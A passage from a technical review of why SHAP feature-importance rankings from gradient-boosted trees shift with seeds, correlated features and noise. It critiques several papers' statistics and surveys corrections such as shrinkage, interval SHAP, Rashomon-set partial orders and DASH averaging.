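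Computing SHAP on held-out rows instead of training rows barely changes its bias toward features with many distinct values. Sun generated 50 independent features, with the number of distinct values rising from two for the first to 51 for the last, and randomly chose five of the first ten to be relevant. Sun then trained XGBoost on 1,000 rows. The AUC here is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant feature outscores a randomly chosen noise feature, so 0.5 is chance. For a binary target, the AUC of global SHAP importance was 0.675 on the training rows and 0.673 on 1,000 held-out rows. For a numerical target with noise variance 100 times the signal variance, it was 0.378 and 0.377, so noise features usually ranked higher.

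The two sets of rows give similar results because global SHAP importance ignores the true outcomes, and a tree that has fitted noise moves the predictions for new rows just as far. Sun's alternative multiplies each tree's SHAP value by the residual the tree was meant to predict, then sums the products over held-out rows. Splits fitted to noise move these rows' predictions in the wrong direction about as often as the right one, so their products largely cancel. This method raised the AUC to 0.752 for the binary target and 0.650 for the numerical one. On real genomic features with a simulated binary target, it raised the AUC only from 0.864 to 0.876.

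The preference doesn't always reverse a ranking. *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* (2023) simulated a target that depended only on the feature with the least varied values, and split-based importance was the only measure that failed to identify it. The signal made up 10% of the target's variance, compared with about 1% in Sun's numerical test.

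### Shrinking scores that do not repeat

Loecher (2023), in *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests*, corrects SHAP by checking whether its values repeat in a second model. The method splits the data in two and trains a forest on each half. Both forests then explain the same half, which gives in-sample values from the forest that trained on those rows and out-of-sample values from the other. For each feature $j$, a regression line predicts the out-of-sample values from the in-sample ones, and its slope $\beta_j$ multiplies the original scores:

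$$\phi_j^{\text{shrunk}}=\beta_j\,\phi_j^{\text{in}}$$

A relevant feature should push the predictions for the same rows in the same direction in both forests, so its slope should stay well above zero, while a noise feature's slope should be near zero. In a simulation with 240 rows and one relevant feature, the in-sample values explained 91% of the variance in the out-of-sample values for that feature and at most 5% for the others. Loecher also tested the correction on 120 rows with one continuous feature and four categorical features with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories, of which only the binary feature was relevant. The correction shrank the irrelevant features' scores towards zero and left the binary feature's score almost unchanged.

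For one passenger in the Titanic data, ordinary SHAP gave the ID number the second-largest influence on the predicted chance of survival. Scrambling the IDs barely changed the spread of their scores, which suggests that the forest had fitted noise. After shrinkage, the ID contributed very little.

Shrunken scores no longer add up to the prediction, so Loecher offers a version that multiplies all of a row's scores by a common factor to restore the total. This can reverse the sign of a score in a single row. Suppose a relevant feature contributes +3 and a noise feature −3.2, for a total of −0.2. Slopes of 1 and 0 shrink the scores to +3 and 0, and restoring the total then changes the relevant feature's score to −0.2. Loecher mainly aims to correct global rankings, which don't need this step.

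The correction can wrongly give both of two near-duplicate columns a score of zero. Suppose floor area is recorded in both metres and feet, and the model that gives the in-sample values uses only metres while the model that gives the out-of-sample values uses only feet. The out-of-sample values for metres are then all zero, so metres gets a slope of zero. The in-sample values for feet are also zero, so both columns score zero although floor area predicts the price well. If both models use metres, metres keeps a high slope and feet still scores zero.

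### Intervals around SHAP values

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, ask how much a SHAP value could change if the training data had a few more rows. They keep the tree's splits fixed and add imaginary rows of unknown class to its leaves. A leaf with 50 positive cases out of 100 has a value of 0.5, and two more rows could move it only to between 0.49 and 0.51. A leaf with one positive case out of two also has a value of 0.5, but two more rows could move it to between 0.25 and 0.75.

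With the splits fixed, a feature's SHAP value is a weighted sum of the leaf values, so intervals for the leaves give an interval for the SHAP value. The pessimistic global score is the average over rows of the smallest absolute value in each row's interval. This penalises features whose credit comes from small leaves, which is often the case for noise features with many distinct values. A "safe" score uses the largest absolute value instead, to avoid discarding features that might matter.

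Zhu and colleagues compared these scores with Loecher's using almost the same test: 2,000 rows, 50 features with increasing numbers of values, and five relevant features among the first ten. The AUCs in the two papers differ considerably:

| Score | Loecher | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SHAP | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Shrunken SHAP | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| SHAP on rows each tree did not train on | 0.73 | 0.85 |
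| Pessimistic interval score | – | 0.83 |
| Safe interval score | – | 0.81 |

The large advantage that Loecher found for shrinkage does not recur here. Leaf size may be part of the reason. Loecher grew deep trees with as little as one row per leaf, and *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (2019) reports that SHAP's preference for many-valued features grows with tree depth. Zhu and colleagues chose minimum leaf sizes of 5, 10 or 20 in their main experiments. If they did the same here, shrinkage had less noise to correct in ordinary SHAP. Chance may also contribute, since Zhu and colleagues averaged over only 5 repetitions and Loecher over 100. The pessimistic score's lead of 0.01 over ordinary SHAP is too small to matter much.

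Neither paper tested its correction on boosted trees. Zhu and colleagues checked their intervals against retraining on 100 resampled data sets. For random forests, features with wider intervals also tended to vary more across retrained models, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.92. For single trees, the correlations were only 0.36 to 0.57.

Intervals based on fixed splits don't account for the possibility that the learner might have chosen a different column. In the metres model, the interventional SHAP value for feet is zero whatever the leaf values, so its interval runs from 0 to 0. Yet swapping the columns would give feet all the credit.

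## How common is the problem, and how can it be detected?

Retraining changes the SHAP ranking of a boosted model a lot on some data sets and hardly at all on others. Caraker and colleagues ran the same workflow 50 times on each of three public data sets, with the same training and test rows every time. Each run trained 30 XGBoost models with different hyperparameters (settings such as tree depth and learning rate), kept the best one and ranked the features by its global SHAP importance. Stability is again the average rank correlation between runs. The last column shows a rough estimate, based on this correlation, of the share of feature pairs that two runs put in opposite orders, which would be 50% for random rankings.

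| Data set | Features | Stability | Pairs in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer Wisconsin | 30 | 0.376 | 37% |
| Superconductor | 81 | 0.840 | 18% |
| California Housing | 8 | 0.969 | 8% |

In the Breast Cancer dataset, which describes cell nuclei from tumour samples, 21 feature pairs have correlations above 0.9, because radius, perimeter and area all measure size. The California Housing dataset has only a few pairs above 0.7.

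The very low figure for Breast Cancer probably comes more from the choice of hyperparameters than from correlated features swapping places under a new seed. When Caraker and colleagues picked the best of 200 models instead of 30, stability fell further, to 0.339. In another experiment on these data, all 30 candidate models had identical validation accuracy, so the choice among them was arbitrary. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, the same researchers trained 50 XGBoost models on Breast Cancer with identical hyperparameters. On average, any two of those models ordered 36.6 of the 435 feature pairs (8%) differently. An analyst who retunes a model every quarter should therefore expect much larger changes in the ranking than one who only changes the seed.

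### Separating the seed from the data

In the simulation where Caraker and colleagues crossed seven data samples with seven model seeds, the seed accounted for 40.6% of the variance in importance and the data sample for 37.6%. This difference is too small to show which source matters more. With only seven levels of each, chance alone could make one source look more than five times as large as the other, and here the ratio is 1.08. The result supports the weaker claim that a new seed can matter about as much as a new sample of 5,000 rows.

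*The Attribution Impossibility* reports several experiments on the Breast Cancer dataset that differ in what they vary. It counts a pair of features as unstable when the pair's flip rate exceeds 10%, but it defines that rate in two ways. One is the share of models that put the two features in the less common order, which can't exceed 50%. The other is the share of all pairs of models that disagree about the order. If 10% of the models are in the minority, about 18% of model pairs disagree, so a smaller minority is enough to make a feature pair count as unstable under the pairwise definition.

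| What differed between the 50 models | Unstable feature pairs, out of 435 |
|---|---|
| Seed, and the split into training and test rows | 162 (37%) |
| Seed | 102 (23%) |
| Seed, in a separate experiment | 67 (15%) |
| Training rows (a random 80% for each model) | 45 (10%) |
| Seed, with row and column sampling turned off | 0 |

The paper divides 102 by 162 and attributes about 63% of the instability to the models themselves and the rest to the changing test rows. But a new split also changes the training rows, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the test rows. The two counts also seem to use different definitions. The maximum flip rate is 0.51 with a fixed split, which is possible only under the pairwise definition, and exactly 0.500 with new splits, which 50 models can produce only under the other definition. Using the same definition for both counts would widen the gap between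 23% and 37%.

The least stable pair is worst perimeter and worst area, where "worst" refers to the largest nuclei in a sample. Their correlation is 0.98 and their flip rate is 48%. One has an average importance of 0.901 and the other 0.940. Mean area and mean concave points also have a high correlation, 0.82, but their flip rate is only 2% because one is clearly more important than the other. Correlation therefore makes a ranking unstable mainly when the features also have similar importance.

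The same experiment with new splits gave 162 unstable pairs in XGBoost, 183 in LightGBM and 160 in CatBoost. CatBoost adds noise when it compares splits, while XGBoost and LightGBM favour the earlier column in a tie. The similar counts therefore suggest that tie-breaking contributes little to this kind of instability. Few of the 435 pairs are close enough to identical to tie often.

### A survey of 77 data sets

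*The Attribution Impossibility* also surveys 77 public data sets, mostly from OpenML's CC-18 benchmark. For each one, it trains 20 XGBoost models with different seeds, using 80% of the rows and 80% of the columns for each tree, and computes global SHAP importance on the same 500 rows. A data set counts as unstable if at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 has a flip rate over 10%, meaning at least 3 of the 20 models rank the pair in the less common order.

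By that criterion, 52 of the 77 data sets (68%) are unstable, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 77%. The rate depends strongly on the number of features:

| Features | Data sets | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 34 | 12 (35%) |
| 20 to 99 | 29 | 27 (93%) |
| 100 or more | 14 | 13 (93%) |

Much of this increase could come from the criterion. A table with 100 features has 4,950 pairs of features, and one unstable pair is enough to meet the criterion, even if neither feature matters to the predictions. According to the paper's introduction, the most important feature changes in 68% of the data sets, but the survey did not measure whether the most important feature changed.

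The survey's figure of 68% could be too low or too high. The paper calls it a conservative lower bound because 20 models often miss a borderline pair. If the true rate for a pair is exactly 10%, the survey detects it only 32% of the time. (Elsewhere the paper gives 60%, which is the figure for a true rate of 15%.) But the survey can also flag pairs that it shouldn't. It flags a pair with a true rate of 5% in 7.5% of cases, and if a data set had 50 such pairs that varied independently, it would flag at least one of them 98% of the time.

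Counting unstable pairs gives a better idea of how much of a ranking is affected. For a separate test on 11 data sets, the paper reports the share of unstable pairs among all pairs of features, correlated or not. The share ranged from none of the 6 pairs in Iris to 39% in Breast Cancer, with a median of 28%. California Housing had one unstable pair out of 28.

Class imbalance and missing values make the problem worse. In simulations with two groups of five features and a correlation of 0.8, 7 of the 20 within-group pairs were unstable when the two classes were equally common, and all 20 were unstable when one class was five times as common as the other. At a correlation of 0.9, randomly deleting 10% of the values raised the number of unstable pairs from 12 to 20.

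### Credit and freight models

The top of a SHAP ranking is often more stable than the middle. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 XGBoost models with the same hyperparameters and different seeds to predict defaults among 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan. The models performed almost equally well, with AUCs between 0.774 and 0.781. Credit limit ranked first in 96 of them, but one feature from the middle of the ranking ranged from 15th to 61st out of 79.

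Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, found a similar pattern in models that predict whether medical supplies travel by air. They trained each type of model 100 times on new splits of 5,964 shipments with 47 features, and compared the SHAP rankings from the first 20 runs. The average rank correlation between those runs was 0.76 to 0.79 for gradient boosting and random forests, compared with 0.92 for logistic regression. But two boosted models usually shared at least four of their top five features, and most of the disagreement came from features with scores close to zero.

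Correlated features can have a stable importance ranking. In data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, *The Attribution Impossibility* found no unstable pairs. Borrowers' age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but age is about three times as important to the models, so retraining doesn't reverse their ranking.

Explanations of single decisions can still change from model to model when a group of features matters a lot. The paper simulated 10,000 loan applications with five income features, such as salary and bonus, correlated at 0.7. For 43.2% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason for rejection depended on which of 25 XGBoost models produced the explanation.

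### Other causes of unstable rankings

Some evidence cited for this problem measures something broader. Cickovic and Serafino simulated tables of 50,000 rows and 50 features with a linear target for *Explainability in machine learning* (June 2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog that gives their own views. They fitted linear regression, random forests, gradient boosting and neural networks, explained each with SHAP and three other methods, and compared the resulting rankings of the top ten features with the true coefficients over 500 runs. The rank correlation was close to 1 when features were independent, but its median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8 when they were correlated, even though the median correlation between features was only about 0.20.

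This simulation doesn't isolate boosting, because it pools results from four kinds of model. It also measures agreement with the coefficients rather than between retrained models. A linear regression on 50,000 rows should recover the coefficients almost exactly at such modest correlations. Any large drop in agreement for that model would have to come from the explanation method or from differences in feature scale, since the coefficients alone don't determine how far a feature moves the predictions.

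The SHAP calculation can add randomness of its own. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) use the term explanation multiplicity for cases where repeated runs of the same procedure give substantially different explanations of one prediction. They measured the effect of training by changing the model's seed with the explanation settings fixed, and the effect of the explanation by keeping the trained model and using a new seed to draw a different background sample of 100 rows.

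Training generally caused more disagreement than the background sample on two small data sets, with 392 and 988 rows. The background sample caused more on two large ones, with about 45,000 rows each. A likely reason is that more training rows determine the model more precisely, while a background sample of 100 rows stays just as noisy.

Hwang and colleagues studied five types of model, including XGBoost, and estimated SHAP values by sampling. TreeSHAP avoids part of the resulting noise because it computes exact values, and its path-dependent version needs no background sample. With interventional TreeSHAP, analysts should use the same background rows for every model they compare, or some of the differences between models will come from the background rows.

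Their results also show why a comparison should include ranks. If two features score 0.10 and 0.09 in one run and 0.09 and 0.10 in the next, the scores have barely changed but the order has reversed. On a large credit data set, the overall distance between explanations almost never exceeded the benchmark Hwang and colleagues chose for random variation, but differences between the sets of top three features exceeded their benchmark in 10% to 65% of comparisons, depending on the model and sampling method.

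### Four ways to test a ranking

Four experiments can show why one feature outranks another. Each should change one thing and keep the rest fixed, including the rows that SHAP explains. The examples all use the four-house model with ten trees and XGBoost's default sampling settings. Scores are global SHAP importance, and error is the average absolute difference between prediction and price.

| Experiment | Metres | Feet | Error |
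|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Swap the two columns | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Insert a copy of metres as the first column | 0 (copy: 4.5) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Change the seed | 4.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Drop metres | – | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Drop feet | 4.5 | – | 0.5 |
| Drop both | – | – | 5 |

Reordering the columns isolates the effect of position. If the scores move and the predictions barely change, the learner was breaking ties by column order. Column sampling should be off for this test. Otherwise the program may draw the same column positions, which now hold different features, and the trees will change even without any ties. If column sampling stays on, the comparison has to use averages over many seeds for each column order.

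When a copy of a feature is inserted, the right answer about the data is known in advance, because the copy and the original carry exactly the same information. The test therefore isolates how the learner and the chosen version of SHAP divide credit between them. It is worth running with the copy before the original and again with the copy after it, then with increasing amounts of noise added to the copy to see when position stops mattering. With column sampling, the copy can also raise the combined score, because a tree with a 50% chance of drawing any given column has a 75% chance of drawing at least one of the two.

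Retraining with new seeds isolates the randomness in training if the training and test rows stay the same. Caraker and colleagues recommend it as a routine check before trusting a ranking. A seed has an effect only if the program draws random numbers. XGBoost uses them mainly for row and column sampling, which are both off by default. With those defaults, a new seed produces the same trees. In the Breast Cancer experiment without sampling, all 50 models gave identical rankings.

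Identical rankings of this kind are not evidence that the ranking is robust. An analyst can spot the problem by comparing the models' predictions. If they match to the last digit for every seed, changing the seed had no effect. Turning on row sampling, or training each model on a different random subset of the rows, makes the models differ, but neither exposes exact duplicates, because the two columns still tie on every subset. Only reordering the columns, or giving some trees one copy without the other, reveals that the feet column could have had the credit.

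Dropping a feature and retraining the model shows whether the other features can replace it. If the error stays the same and another feature's score rises to compensate, the two are substitutes. The analyst should also drop such features together, because in the house example neither column seems necessary until both are gone. On real data, if training is random, the analyst should repeat each version with several seeds, because a small rise in error may be due to chance.

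*The Attribution Impossibility* suggests grouping features with correlations above 0.5 to decide which to test together. For trees, rank correlation is the better choice, because a feature and its logarithm always have a rank correlation of 1 and offer the same splits, but their ordinary correlation can be much lower.

### The multi-model Z-test

Once several models are available, *The Attribution Impossibility* proposes a test for each pair of features. For each of $M$ models, it takes the difference $D_i$ between the two features' global SHAP importance, and then computes

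$$Z=\frac{|\bar D|}{s/\sqrt{M}}$$

where $\bar D$ is the average difference and $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences. The paper treats a pair as unstable if $Z$ is below 1.96.

Suppose five models give differences of 0.30, −0.28, 0.25, −0.31 and 0.29. One feature leads by a wide margin in each model, but which one leads varies between models. The average difference is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.316, so $Z=0.05/(0.316/\sqrt5)$, or about 0.35, and the test correctly flags the pair. Two of the five models put the features in the less common order, a flip rate of 40%, and 6 of the 10 pairs of models disagree.

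A high $Z$ is harder to interpret. The paper states that a $Z$ of at least 1.96 keeps the flip rate at or below about 2.5%, but its own formula contradicts this. If the differences are normally distributed, the chance that a new model reverses the average order is approximately

$$\text{flip rate}=\Phi\left(-\frac{|\bar D|}{s}\right)=\Phi\left(-\frac{Z}{\sqrt M}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The figure of 2.5% is $\Phi(-1.96)$, which leaves out the division by $\sqrt M$. With 25 models, a $Z$ of 1.96 implies a flip rate of $\Phi(-0.392)$, or about 35%.

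| Number of models | Flip rate implied by $Z=1.96$ | $Z$ needed for a flip rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19% | 2.9 |
| 10 | 27% | 4.1 |
| 25 | 35% | 6.4 |
| 50 | 39% | 9.1 |
| 100 | 42% | 12.8 |

$Z$ measures how certain we can be that the two features differ on average across models. That certainty grows with every model added, while the chance that the next model reverses them stays the same. A pair with a true flip rate of 35% would typically have a $Z$ of about 0.9 with 5 models and 3.9 with 100. Training enough models can therefore give a "stable" result for almost any pair whose average scores differ at all.

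The cutoff of 1.96 is also too low for five models, the number the paper recommends for this step. The standard deviation estimated from so few models is uncertain, so the correct 5% cutoff comes from the t-distribution and is 2.78. At 1.96, about 12% of interchangeable pairs would be classified as different.

Dividing the average difference by $s$ alone avoids the first problem, and the paper's data support that measure. Among 1,325 correlated pairs from six data sets, those with a ratio between 0.5 and 1 had an average flip rate of 22.9%, close to the predicted 22.7%. All 228 pairs with a ratio above 1.96 had flip rates under 5%. For ratios below 0.5, the formula predicted 40% but the measured rate was 18%. Pairs of features that most models ignore could explain this gap, since two scores of zero count as a tie rather than a reversal.

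The simplest alternative is to count how many models reverse the pair's ranking and report the uncertainty. If none of 5 independently trained models reverses it, the true reversal rate could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 10% takes 29 models with no reversals.

*The Attribution Impossibility* supports the Z-test with a correlation of −0.89 between $Z$ and the flip rate on the Breast Cancer dataset. Part of this correlation arises because $Z$ and the flip rate are computed from the same scores. With random numbers in place of those scores, the correlation was still −0.56.

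The paper's example code has a more practical flaw. It trains 25 XGBoost models and changes only the seed, leaving row and column sampling at their defaults. The paper gives the default row-sampling fraction as 0.8, but XGBoost's default is 1, so the 25 models would be identical. The difference between any two features' scores would then have a standard deviation of zero, so $Z$ would be infinite whenever the scores were unequal, and the code would print no warnings.

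### Screening with a single model

Training many models can be expensive, so *The Attribution Impossibility* also offers a screen that needs only one. It computes the share of trees that use each feature, $\hat p_j$ and $\hat p_k$, and compares the two:

$$Z^{\text{split}}=\frac{|\hat p_j-\hat p_k|}{\sqrt{\bigl[\hat p_j(1-\hat p_j)+\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)\bigr]/T_{\text{eff}}}}$$

Here $T_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of trees, which is smaller than the actual number because each tree depends on earlier ones. For 100 trees and a learning rate of 0.1, the paper gives a value of about 74. If one feature appears in 40% of the trees and another in 30%, the result is 1.28. This is below 1.96, so the screen flags the pair as possibly unstable.

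On the Breast Cancer data set, the screen flagged 49 pairs, of which 46 had flip rates above 10%, but it found only 27% of the unstable pairs. The paper reports that the screen's precision, the share of flagged pairs that are unstable, is 94% to 100% on small, clean data sets and drops to between 48% and 67% on those with many features. One exception in its results is a diabetes data set with only ten features, where precision was 50%.

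The detection rate is low partly because the screen flags only features that one model uses about equally often. If boosting has concentrated the splits on one member of a correlated pair, their frequencies differ, so the screen doesn't flag them, even though another seed might concentrate the splits on the other member. The house model is the extreme case, with metres in 100% of the trees and feet in none. A flag is a good reason to train more models, but the absence of a flag is weak evidence of stability.

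### The Feature Stability Index

Caraker and colleagues propose a score for each feature instead of each pair. For every row, they compute the standard deviation of the feature's SHAP value across models. They average these over the rows and divide by the feature's importance:

$$\text{FSI}_j=\frac{\bar\sigma_j}{\bar I_j+10^{-8}}$$

Here $\bar\sigma_j$ is the average standard deviation, and $\bar I_j$ is the global importance computed after averaging the models' SHAP values. The tiny constant prevents division by zero. If half the models give all of a group's credit to metres and half give it all to feet, each feature has an index of 1. If one model in ten gives all the credit to feet, the index for feet is 3.

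They then plot each feature's index against its importance and split the plot at the median of each. Features with high importance and a high index are supposed to belong to correlated groups, where individual ranks are not very reliable. Features with high importance and a low index are called "robust drivers".

Because the formula divides by importance, unimportant features tend to have a high index whether or not they are correlated with anything. In the simulations, the group of features with no effect on the target had an average index of 0.905 when all features were uncorrelated, while features that affected the target averaged only 0.461 at a correlation of 0.95. Within each simulation, the index rose with correlation, but it mostly reproduced the importance ranking in reverse, and the rank correlation between index and importance was at least 0.99 in absolute value.

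That near-perfect reversal makes the plot a poor way to detect correlated features. If the most important half of the features also has the lowest index values, hardly any features can fall in the quadrant for correlated groups. Yet at a correlation of 0.95, every feature in the simulation belongs to a correlated group.

The index can also miss reversals between two important features. On Breast Cancer, the plot classifies both worst perimeter and worst area as robust drivers, but *The Attribution Impossibility* reports a 48% flip rate for the pair. Both features can be reliably important even when their order is nearly random. The index is more useful for comparing features of similar importance, or one feature under different training settings.

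It also depends on the models differing. If every model breaks ties in favour of metres, both columns have an index of 0, and the plot labels the feet column "confirmed unimportant".

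## Does averaging over models or grouping features solve it?

When retraining keeps reversing the order of two features, an analyst can average their scores over many models or give the features one joint score. Both approaches involve some loss, which *The Attribution Impossibility* proves is unavoidable whenever good models rank the same two features in different orders.

### The impossibility theorem

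The theorem adds completeness to faithfulness and stability. A complete ranking puts one feature of every pair above the other. A stable ranking is still the same for every model, but a faithful one here only has to avoid reversing the order of a model's scores. If one model scores metres above feet and another scores feet above metres, no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful to both.

To prove this, suppose that a ranking is faithful, stable and complete. Because it is complete, it puts either metres or feet on top. If metres is on top, stability means that it is also on top for the model that scores feet higher, so the ranking is not faithful to that model. If feet is on top, the ranking is not faithful to the model that scores metres higher. Therefore, no ranking can have all three properties.

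Under the paper's stricter formal definition of faithfulness, a tie is unfaithful too, so faithfulness and stability conflict even without completeness. The weaker definition used here fits the paper's conclusion that analysts can escape the conflict by accepting ties.

The proof needs only two models that rank the features in opposite orders, which the paper calls the Rashomon property. It doesn't depend on boosting, SHAP or correlation, so the result is very general. But one reversed model in a million is enough, so the result doesn't show how often the order changes. It also doesn't apply where training can produce only one model. For example, on the house data with default settings and a fixed column order, "metres above feet" is complete, stable and faithful. The paper lists deterministic training and built-in feature preferences as exceptions.

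The paper's numerical claims need further assumptions. Its ratio of $1/(1-\rho^2)$ between the first feature used and the others depends on how boosting distributes splits, and the ratio in its own split counts was far lower at high correlation. Its claim that any fixed ranking is wrong for half of the models requires two features that are interchangeable in the population and a training procedure that treats them alike. Few real pairs meet both conditions, so the paper's comparison of SHAP fairness audits to "a coin flip" holds only for features of nearly equal importance. It is unclear how close the importances must be, because for two features with a correlation of 0.9 and coefficients that differ by 0.2, the paper reports a flip rate of 48% in one simulation and zero in another.

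### Ranking only what all good models agree on

An alternative is to drop completeness and report only the comparisons that hold in every good model. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, do this with the Rashomon set, a concept they credit to a 2019 paper by Fisher, Rudin and Dominici. It contains every model $h$ in a class $\mathcal H$ whose average loss on the data is at most a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$:

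$$\mathcal R(\epsilon)=\{h\in\mathcal H:\hat L(h)\le\epsilon\}$$

Correlation between two features widens this set in the direction that shifts weight from one to the other. Let A and B have variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, and let the target be $(A+B)/2$ plus noise. Moving a weight of $t$ from B to A in a linear model adds $2(1-\rho)t^2$ to the expected squared error. If the tolerance allows an increase of 0.01, $t$ can reach 0.22 at $\rho=0.9$, so A's weight can range from 0.28 to 0.72. At $\rho=0.99$, $t$ can reach 0.71, so A's weight can range from −0.21 to 1.21.

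For one row $x$, Laberge and colleagues rank feature $i$ no higher than feature $j$ only if every model in the set does:

$$i\preceq j\iff|\phi_i(h,x)|\le|\phi_j(h,x)|\ \text{ for all }h\in\mathcal R(\epsilon)$$

The result is a partial order, in which some pairs of features have no ranking. In their introductory example, the true function treats two correlated features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, identically. They trained five neural networks, and four gave $x_2$ more credit than $x_1$ for the row being explained. The fifth, which had the second-lowest test error, reversed the two. Averaging gave $x_2$ a score of 4.65 and $x_1$ a score of 3.90, which suggests a difference that the true function does not have. The partial order puts both above a third feature and leaves them unranked against each other.

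Laberge and colleagues prove that every comparison in the partial order also holds in the averaged ranking, provided the set includes all the averaged models. For averaged SHAP values, this is because the averages must have the same order if $j$ has at least as large a score as $i$ in every model and neither feature's score changes sign. A comparison in the averaged ranking may not hold in the partial order, as $x_1$ and $x_2$ show.

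The Rashomon set can include the feet model even if XGBoost never builds it, because membership depends on a model's loss and not on how a program searches for splits. But the method has a drawback for near-duplicates, because it leaves out any feature whose score does not have the same sign in every model. Feet scores zero in the metres model and metres scores zero in the feet model, so if the set contained both models, the method would drop both columns from the explanation, although floor area predicts the price. In the linear example at $\rho=0.99$, it would drop A and B because either weight can be negative.

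Laberge and colleagues avoided much of this problem in their house-price example by keeping only one feature from each pair with a rank correlation above 0.55. They also had to choose an error tolerance, and a higher tolerance admits more models, which agree on fewer comparisons between features. Their exact calculations cover additive models, kernel ridge regression and random forests, but not boosted trees. For boosted trees, an analyst can only sample good models, and the sample may miss important disagreements.

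### How DASH averages SHAP values

Instead of looking for unanimous comparisons, Caraker and colleagues average SHAP values with a method called DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP). It has five steps:

1. Train 200 XGBoost models with random hyperparameters, letting each tree use only 10% to 50% of the columns.
2. Keep the models whose validation score is close to the best. In the simulations at a correlation of 0.9, about 46 of the 200 passed.
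3. Choose up to 30 models that use different features. Starting with the most accurate model, DASH repeatedly adds the one whose split-gain scores differ most from those of the closest model already chosen. It stops early if the remaining models are too similar, usually after about 12.
4. Compute interventional SHAP values for each chosen model on the same held-out rows and average them entry by entry.
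5. Compute the Feature Stability Index and plot it against importance.

Suppose half of the models chosen for the house data use only metres and half use only feet. A large house gets SHAP values of 4.5 for metres and 0 for feet from the first half, and the reverse from the second, so each column averages 2.25.

DASH averages each row's SHAP values across models, then takes absolute values to compute the global score. *The Attribution Impossibility* instead averages the models' global scores, which are already absolute. If a feature contributes +3 to a prediction in one model and −3 in another, DASH gives it zero for that row and the other method gives it 3. DASH therefore reduces the scores of features that different models use to fit different noise.

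The obvious comparison is seed averaging, which averages SHAP values over models trained with the same hyperparameters but different seeds. In the simulation with ten groups of five features and a linear target, the two methods were equally stable at a correlation of 0.9. Stability is again the average rank correlation between repetitions, and spread measures how unequally the features in a group share credit.

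| Method | Models explained | Stability | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 30 tuned models | 1 | 0.958 | 0.232 |
| Best of 200 tuned models | 1 | 0.964 | 0.214 |
| Seed averaging | 30 | 0.977 | 0.182 |
| Random choice among DASH's accurate models | 30 | 0.976 | 0.187 |
| DASH | about 12 | 0.977 | 0.176 |

Choosing randomly among the models that passed the accuracy filter worked almost as well as DASH's selection, so averaging independent models accounts for nearly all the gain in stability. DASH's selection made credit slightly more equal than random choice did, but the difference in spread between DASH and seed averaging was not statistically significant. DASH took 140 seconds per repetition, compared with 234 for seed averaging, mainly because DASH computed SHAP values for fewer models. Seed averaging with 12 models would save time in the same way.

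With the nonlinear target, DASH was more stable than seed averaging only at high correlations:

| Correlation | One tuned model | Seed averaging | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.931 | 0.935 | 0.933 |
| 0.5 | 0.850 | 0.860 | 0.857 |
| 0.7 | 0.845 | 0.853 | 0.858 |
| 0.9 | 0.811 | 0.857 | 0.887 |
| 0.95 | 0.801 | 0.859 | 0.884 |

Caraker and colleagues suggest that models with varied hyperparameters and column subsets learn different interactions, which a new seed alone would not produce. The results on real data also point to the varied hyperparameters, and not to the selection step, as the main source of DASH's advantage:

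| Data set | One tuned model | Seed averaging | Random choice | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.919 | 0.925 |
| Superconductor | 0.840 | 0.924 | 0.968 | 0.964 |

On the Superconductor data, simply taking the most accurate models gave a higher stability of 0.976. On California Housing, one tuned model already reached 0.969, compared with 0.977 for seed averaging and 0.978 for DASH.

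Averaging over models reduces the variation due to the data sample much less than the variation due to the model seed. In the experiment that crossed data samples with model seeds, DASH reduced the seed variation by 86% compared with one tuned model, but the sample variation by only 31%. Every model in the average learns from the same rows, so a chance pattern in those rows can affect all of them.

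### Averages do not produce ties

*The Attribution Impossibility* describes averaging over models as a way to give up a complete ranking and let interchangeable features tie. Its proof assumes a balanced set of models, in which each feature in a group is used first in the same number of models. In practice, two averages are almost never exactly equal, so sorting them gives a complete ranking again.

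If two features are interchangeable, the difference between their average scores shrinks as the number of models grows, but its sign remains random. Two independent averages would give opposite rankings half the time, whether each used 5 models or 5,000. Analysts who want to report ties need a rule for declaring them, such as a minimum difference they consider meaningful.

When the features do differ slightly, averaging eventually finds the right order. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between their expected scores and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that difference across models. For a 5% chance of getting the order wrong, the paper gives the required number of models as

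$$M\approx2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

| $\Delta/\sigma$ | Models needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 11 |
| 0.15 | about 120 |
| 0.05 | about 1,080 |

The ratio of 0.15 is the paper's estimate for the features worst perimeter and worst area in the Breast Cancer data. The flip rate for this pair was 45% with one model, 45% when averaging 10, 30% with 25 and zero with 50. But the experiment trained only 50 models, so there was no second average of 50 to compare with the first. The formula implies that a new set of 50 would get the order wrong about 14% of the time.

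The paper also claims that no unbiased method can estimate the expected scores with less variance than a plain average. The proof assumes the scores are normally distributed, which was roughly true for most Breast Cancer pairs. For some distributions with heavier tails, the median is more precise. If the scores follow a Laplace distribution, for example, the median score across many models has half the variance of the mean.

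### Is equal credit the right answer?

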